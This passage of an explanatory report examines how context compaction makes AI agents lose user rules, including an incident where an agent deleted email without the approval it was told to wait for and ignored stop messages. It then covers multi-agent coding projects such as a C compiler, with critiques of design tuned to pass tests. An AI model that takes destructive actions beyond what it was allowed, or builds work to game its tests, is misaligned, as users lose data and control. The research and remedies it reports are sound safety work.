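| Emails 1 to 350 | 140,000 tokens | |
| Summary: "Goal: clear old newsletters and promotions out of the inbox. 350 emails reviewed, 140 marked for deletion (IDs below). Next: finish the review and clear the marked emails." | | 1,000 tokens |
| Emails 351 to 375 | 10,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
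| Total | 152,020 tokens | 13,000 tokens |

The numbers in the summary are correct, and the work would continue smoothly from it. But the summary changes a request for suggestions into a plan to delete, and the model has a tool for deleting. A test on an inbox of 50 emails could not have revealed the problem, because the agent would use about 22,000 tokens and never compact its history.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a summary can keep a task but omit the condition attached to it. A model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without knowing that it should wait. In the paper's experiments, models dropped lasting constraints even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for them.

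A summary is more likely to drop an instruction that came early in the history. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted rules at different points in 100,000-token histories of an agent using tools. With one common summary prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. The request for a summary comes at the end, so the first message is the furthest from it.

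### How often rules disappear

Wang and colleagues also re-created Yue's case. They gave gpt-oss-120b a simulated inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until the user said so. The harness summarised the history when it reached 100,000 tokens. The researchers generated 20 summaries and continued the conversation from each with five neutral messages, such as "Keep going."

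The agent deleted no mail before compaction in any session, but it did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 continuations. In 75 of the 100, the summary had left out the instruction. The agent deleted mail in 28 of those 75 (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept the instruction. The 100 continuations share only 20 summaries, so the exact rate is uncertain. The experiment shows that compaction can produce what Yue described, but not that it did so in her case.

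In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each session began with a rule, continued with routine work and ended with a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule that it could still read in full. After the history was compacted, models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When no rule was given, models carried out the same kinds of request in 47% of runs.

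Violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of safety norms, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. Models are trained to avoid such acts and often refuse them even without an instruction, but a spending limit exists only in the prompt.

Rule-breaking depended more on the summary than on the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which inflates these rates. Raising the summary limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of rules kept in the summary from 23% to 88%.

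Salle and colleagues gave their agents much longer jobs. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out about 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65. Only runs that were summarised many times have these later summaries, so part of the rise may reflect which models those runs used. Omissions varied greatly between models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

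Most of this did not show in the agents' scores. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, made no measurable difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a developer who checked only the scores would conclude that compaction is harmless. After compaction, an agent can reread its files to find out what it has built, but it can't recover the rule about the internet that way because no file contains it.

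Estimates of how often summaries lose instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that 17% of inserted rules survived on average across the methods they tested. Many of their histories were stitched together from separate conversations, so the rule had little to do with the text around it, and most of the summarisers were small open models. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions. The next summary kept 81% of them, but it lost 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, the kind Yue gave, compared with 6% of those about what to build.

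### Ways to keep the instruction

The most reliable remedy is to keep the rule out of the part that the summariser rewrites. Chen put the same rule in different places and then compacted the history. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry, but did not rise when it was in the system message, which the harness did not change. A harness can also "pin" a rule stored elsewhere by copying it back word for word after each compaction. Chen's pinned rules took about 47 tokens, and agents that had them still completed 99% of permitted actions.

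Before a rule can be pinned, something has to recognise it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting rule to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. Over 90% of the rules survived. But rules are never removed from the list, so an instruction to wait could remain after the user has given approval.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
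| Rule in the system message (Chen) | Rule violations | 40% | 0% |
| Pinned rule (Chen) | Rule violations | 40% | 0% |
| Separate list of rules (Wang and colleagues) | Choices that follow the rule | 54% | 93–96% |
| User restates the rule once (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with unapproved deletions | 30% | 13% |
| Full history saved to a file (Salle and colleagues) | GPT-5.3-Codex's score at reproducing research papers | 38% | 24% |

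Each choice in the third row had two options, so 54% is little better than guessing. OpenClaw now carries a copy of the user's active request from summary to summary, which is close to pinning. According to its documentation, older details and pending requests may still be lost when a summary fails its checks.

Another option is for the harness to replace old tool results with a placeholder and leave the user's words in place, since nearly all the text in an inbox task is email. Salle and colleagues found that this kept scores about the same, but they combined it with ordinary summaries, which could still drop a rule.

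Keeping notes in files doesn't fully protect an agent from losing an instruction. codepointer explains in *8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context* that OpenClaw can run a silent extra turn before compaction, in which the agent writes what matters to files that the harness loads into later sessions. This feature existed before the incident, but none of the accounts mentions whether it ran. The agent decides what to write, so it can overlook the same short instruction that a summariser would. A user can avoid this by writing the instruction into such a file themselves.

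Retrieval has a similar weakness, because the old messages are still on disk but a model must detect that something may be missing before it looks for them. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and put its location in the summary, no model's score clearly improved. They did not report whether agents used the file to recover lost rules.

Some developers train models to manage their own memory. Cursor trains its coding model Composer to summarise its work during reinforcement learning, and a method called MemAgent trains a model to maintain a memory of fixed length while it reads. Such training should improve what a model remembers about its task, but it will protect a rule only if breaking the rule reduces the model's reward. Salle and colleagues list these methods but did not test whether they prevent the loss of rules.

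### Rules in the prompt and rules in the harness

All these remedies put the rule back into the model's context, but the model may still break it. In 13 of the inbox sessions, the agent deleted mail even though the researchers had just restated the instruction. One agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The tool ran every call it received, so mail was safe only if the model didn't call it.

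With an approval step, the harness holds each call to the delete tool, shows the user which emails it would remove, and runs it only if the user agrees. The harness stores the approval outside the transcript, so compaction can't erase the requirement and the model can't satisfy it by writing that the user said yes. In the invented example, the bad summary would still lead the model to ask to delete 140 emails, but the user could refuse.

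The check has to cover every way the agent can delete email. Yue's agent used shell commands, so an approval step on a dedicated delete tool would not have stopped it. OpenClaw did have an approval step for commands, since release notes for a version from earlier that month mention improvements to it (OpenClaw, 2026). None of the accounts establishes whether Yue had it switched on. People who have to approve dozens of harmless commands may stop reading them. Read-only access to the mailbox would be simpler and safer for a task that only involves suggesting deletions.

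Many instructions can't become program checks. A harness can block a deletion, but it can't easily enforce a request to be tactful or to explain a choice first. Such requests have to stay in the prompt, where pinning is the better way to protect them.

### Why the stop messages had no effect

Compaction doesn't explain this part of the incident. Yue sent her messages after the deletions had begun, so they were new text rather than old history due to be summarised.

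If a message sent while the agent is working consists entirely of a stop phrase, OpenClaw's harness aborts the run itself. Otherwise, the message goes to the model like any other. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of Yue's commands as stop phrases, but at least two are recent additions. Version 2026.2.24, released just after the incident, added "stop openclaw" and an exact match for "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). This is consistent with the harness having passed her commands to the model as ordinary messages, but none of the accounts gives this as the reason or identifies the version she was running.

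An ordinary message can also arrive too late. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a new message does not interrupt a running tool call, and the model receives it only at the next break between calls. Other settings hold messages until the whole run is over. A single shell command that loops through a mailbox could therefore delete many emails before the model received the user's message. It is also not known which setting Yue used.

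The matching is still strict. "Please stop" on its own aborts a run today, but "please stop deleting my email" is not on the list, so the harness would leave the response to the model.

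## Sixteen agents writing a C compiler

A harness can avoid summarising a long history by starting a new session for each piece of work and saving to files whatever the next session needs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes using this method with 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The copies wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working copy of Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors.

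### A new session whenever one ends

A coding agent normally stops and waits for a person when it needs an answer or treats the task as finished. Carlini put each agent inside a short shell script that loops forever. The script reads a prompt from a file, starts Claude Code with it and saves the output to a log. Whenever a session ends, the script starts another with the same prompt. This is the Ralph loop that Macedo describes, and Carlini ran 16 copies of it in parallel.

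The prompt states the problem and tells Claude to break it into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result is perfect. Claude can't end the loop by declaring success. One agent accidentally ended its loop by running a command that killed every shell on its machine, including the one running the script.

An agent starting a new session has no transcript from earlier ones, so it has to work out the state of the project from the repository, a shared folder whose history is recorded by the program git. The code shows what already works. README and progress files, which agents are prompted to update often, list the remaining tasks and sometimes the approaches that failed. The version history shows who changed what.

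Reading all this takes a significant part of each session. An average session used about a million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens, and cost around $10. But the script supplies the original prompt every session, so no instructions are lost through summarizing. Mistaken conclusions also disappear with the transcript, unless the agent has written them into the notes or the code.

### One task from claim to merge

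Each agent has its own copy of the repository in a container, an environment isolated from the others. No manager agent hands out tasks, and the agents don't message one another.

Suppose the compiler can't yet handle `if` statements, so a test fails. The test is invented, but its format comes from Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's public repository. It is a folder with a short C program and files that give the output and exit code the program should produce. An agent would deal with it like this:

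1. **Orientation.** A new session copies the repository, reads the notes and picks the failing test as the next obvious problem.
2. **Claim.** The agent writes a file called `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt` and sends it to the shared repository. If another agent has just claimed the same task, git refuses the second claim, because the shared copy has changed. The second agent fetches the new version, finds the claim and picks something else.
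3. **Work.** The agent edits the compiler and runs tests until the program gives the right result.
4. **Merge.** It fetches whatever the other agents have added in the meantime and combines it with its own changes. Conflicts are frequent, but Carlini found that Claude could resolve them.
5. **Release.** It sends the merged code to the shared repository and deletes the claim. When the session ends, the script starts the next one.

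*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) measured the benefit of such claims using a more elaborate system that also stores its records in git. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. But a claim covers only a task, not the code that task touches, so two agents with different tasks can still edit the same lines.

### Choosing tests and shortening their output

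Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents working alone will solve whatever problem the tests define. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts that build open-source programs with the new compiler. When he noticed a recurring mistake, he designed a test for it. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added a system that tests every change and enforces the results more strictly.

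He also had to change how the tests reported their results, because a test run can print thousands of lines, which would fill the agent's context window. The harness printed a few lines at most and wrote the details to a log file. Each error in the log had the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so one search would find both. The harness also calculated totals in advance. In the repair loops, the most useful error messages were those that added information, but here the first message could be short because the agent could look up the details itself.

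Claude also can't tell how much time has passed and would keep running tests for hours, so a `--fast` option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent had a different sample that stayed the same from run to run, so a newly failing test pointed to something that agent had just broken. Sixteen independent 10% samples together cover about 81% of the tests, so someone still has to run the full set occasionally.

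### One fault that stopped all sixteen agents

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source project, such as SQLite or Redis. Progress stopped when the agents started trying to compile Linux.

Compiling the Linux kernel is a single huge task, so sixteen agents did no better than one. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes.

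Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler that he could trust to be correct. A compiler processes the kernel's source files separately, and another program joins the results, so two compilers can each build part of the same kernel. A new test harness compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had processed. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search.

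For example, suppose Claude's compiler compiles 64 files, one of them incorrectly. The harness gives 32 of them back to GCC. If the kernel still fails, the bad file is among the 32 that Claude's compiler still handles. Otherwise, it is among the 32 that GCC now compiles. Six rounds of halving leave one file. Another agent starts with a different selection of files and will probably find a different bug, so the agents can work in parallel again.

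Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. To find these pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which shrinks a failing combination until only the parts needed to cause the failure remain.

This method needs a program that already does the job correctly. A team writing a new kind of software wouldn't have one.

### Missing parts and slow code

The first version still depended on GCC for some steps. When an x86 computer starts Linux, it briefly runs 16-bit code, which Linux limits to 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of it, so the compiler called GCC for this step. The agents had also started writing an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run. Both were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

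The programs it compiled were slow. Even with all optimisations on, they were less efficient than programs GCC compiled with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

According to the repository's README, the compiler now uses its own assembler and linker by default and passes all 237 of PostgreSQL's regression tests. It still runs the same optimisations at every optimisation level. It also treats atomic variables, which let parallel parts of a program share data safely, as ordinary ones, so a program may compile without an error or warning and then run incorrectly. But Claude also wrote the README, except for one paragraph in which a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims, that nobody has validated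 the code and that people should not use it.

### A textbook design with good tests

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, read the project's source history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler "a competent textbook implementation", about what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He finds that remarkable, though he sees nothing novel in the compiler. The first major commit already laid out a classic compiler structure, and the agents filled it in.

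Lattner's main criticism is that several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than at handling C in general. He expects the compiler to do badly on code unlike its test suite, and thinks the list of reported bugs confirms this. If he is right, the compiler has the same weakness as AlphaEvolve's tilings, which were reliable only on the grids that were scored.

Compilers also suit this kind of loop unusually well because success is easy to check and decades of compiler code are public. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Lattner replies that GCC and LLVM were clearly in Claude's training data, and that Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself. So the experiment shows agents rebuilding a familiar kind of program against excellent tests, while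 most software projects are less familiar, have weaker tests, or both.

### A browser without a clear target

Weeks before the compiler appeared, Cursor, which makes coding tools, set hundreds of agents to work on a web browser. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they wrote over a million lines in about a week. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

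Cursor first let agents of equal rank claim tasks in one shared file, which they had to lock before editing. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the pace of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Claiming tasks may have worked better for Carlini's agents because each claim had its own file, so no agent had to wait for a lock, and because the failing tests gave them many separate tasks.

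Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which split up the goal and wrote no code, and workers, which each completed one task and reported back. The system reached about 1,000 commits an hour. When Cursor required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could stop all work because many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady number of errors that would need fixing before release. Carlini, by contrast, had tightened his checks.

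Carlini's test suite defined success for the compiler, but neither of Lin's posts describes one that did so for the browser. Given the vague instruction to implement the web's specifications, the agents worked on features that hardly anyone uses. They considered speed only after Lin added explicit requirements and time limits. Lin doesn't say what the browser cost, but says the agents used trillions of tokens, which is at least several hundred times as many as the compiler took.

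### A database with hidden tests

Later in 2026, Cursor had agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without internet access, source code or tests. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin scored the results on a suite of millions of queries that the agents didn't know existed. After four hours, four combinations of models scored between 73% and 85%, and all four eventually reached 100%.

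The same models had done worse with Cursor's earlier harness. The difference was largest with Grok 4.5:

| Grok 4.5 building SQLite | Earlier harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |
| Outcome | Paused before two hours of active work | 80% after four hours |

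In the old harness, planners unknowingly designed the same component more than once, which left three packages for SQL. In the new harness, planners make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the conflicting change or give up their own. When a file grows too large, the harness blocks further changes until another agent splits it up.

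The runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. The most expensive run used GPT-5.5 for everything, and its workers cost $9,373. In the cheapest, Opus 4.8 planned and a less expensive model, Composer 2.5, did the work for $411.

The hidden tests address part of Lattner's criticism, because agents can't tailor a program to tests they have never seen. But his point about public examples still applies, since SQLite's source code is freely available and the models may well have learned from it in training.

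### When several agents beat one

Carlini did not test one agent working alone on the same budget, and Lin graded his single-agent runs only informally. One agent could have used Carlini's outer loop to run the 2,000 sessions one after another. If all 16 agents were busy throughout, that would have taken about 32 weeks instead of two. The parallel agents clearly saved time, but nobody knows whether they wrote a better compiler than one agent would have for the same money.

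*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on smaller tasks. It tested 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and amount of computation the same.

| Task | Team | Score relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Agents under a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents that message one another | +9.2% |
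| Planning in a game | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

The financial questions split into parts that agents could work on separately. In the planning game, each step depended on earlier ones, and dividing a fixed budget left each agent with less room to reason. Adding agents also tended to hurt when a single agent already got more than 45% right. Teams without a coordinator let more errors into the final answer because no agent checked the parts before combining them. Kim and colleagues used measurements like these to correctly predict the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back. Their model explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at choosing a structure than at predicting the gain.

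On questions that require linking several facts, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent matched or beat five kinds of team with the same number of thinking tokens, except when the single agent had trouble using its context. In the simplest case considered in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), splitting the work is better beyond a certain task length, but only if the harm from a long context eventually exceeds the harm from one hand-off. Lin similarly suspects that Cursor's system scales mainly because each agent has less to keep in its context, and less because the agents work in parallel.

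### Changes that work separately and fail together

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied teams of two agents. Each agent received a different request for the same code, and the final program had to satisfy both. In conflicting pairs of requests, one might be to make a sort ignore capitalization and the other to let it run in descending order, so both agents had to change the same line. In complementary pairs, the two changes had to share an interface, such as the format one function uses to pass data to another.

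The table gives Claude Opus 4.8's success rates on 85 pairs. Costs are relative to one agent that received both requests.

| Arrangement | Conflicting pairs | Cost | Complementary pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
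| In parallel, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| In parallel, with free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |

A single agent did best and cost least. Messages between agents helped little, even though they were usually about the right things. Some agents read their messages too late or not at all. Others agreed on a correct design but still failed because they had formatted the shared code differently or had each left the merging to the other.

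When agents worked in parallel, 58% of failures on conflicting pairs involved two changes that each passed its own tests but could not be combined. In 53% of failures on complementary pairs, the changes merged without conflict but used different names or data formats. When agents took turns, the second sometimes overwrote the first one's work. It did so more often when it could read the edit history, apparently because it mistook the earlier changes for failed attempts at its own task.

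These pairs were built to clash, so the rates don't apply to ordinary projects. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) found few unresolved clashes of this kind in code that had already been reviewed. But more agents can make conflicts more common. In the scripted tests of *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), *n* agents rewriting one file at the same time caused *n* − 1 conflicts, up to 31 with 32 agents. Warning the agents made no difference, because the warnings came after the edits. Scheduling the work so the edits never overlapped removed every conflict.

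Better tests for each agent are not enough either. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each parallel agent the tests for its own request, success on conflicting pairs of requests rose only to 38%, while a single agent with both sets of tests reached 98%. Carlini's agents merged their work into the shared code many times a day and tested the combined compiler, so when two changes clashed, a later session could find and repair the failure.
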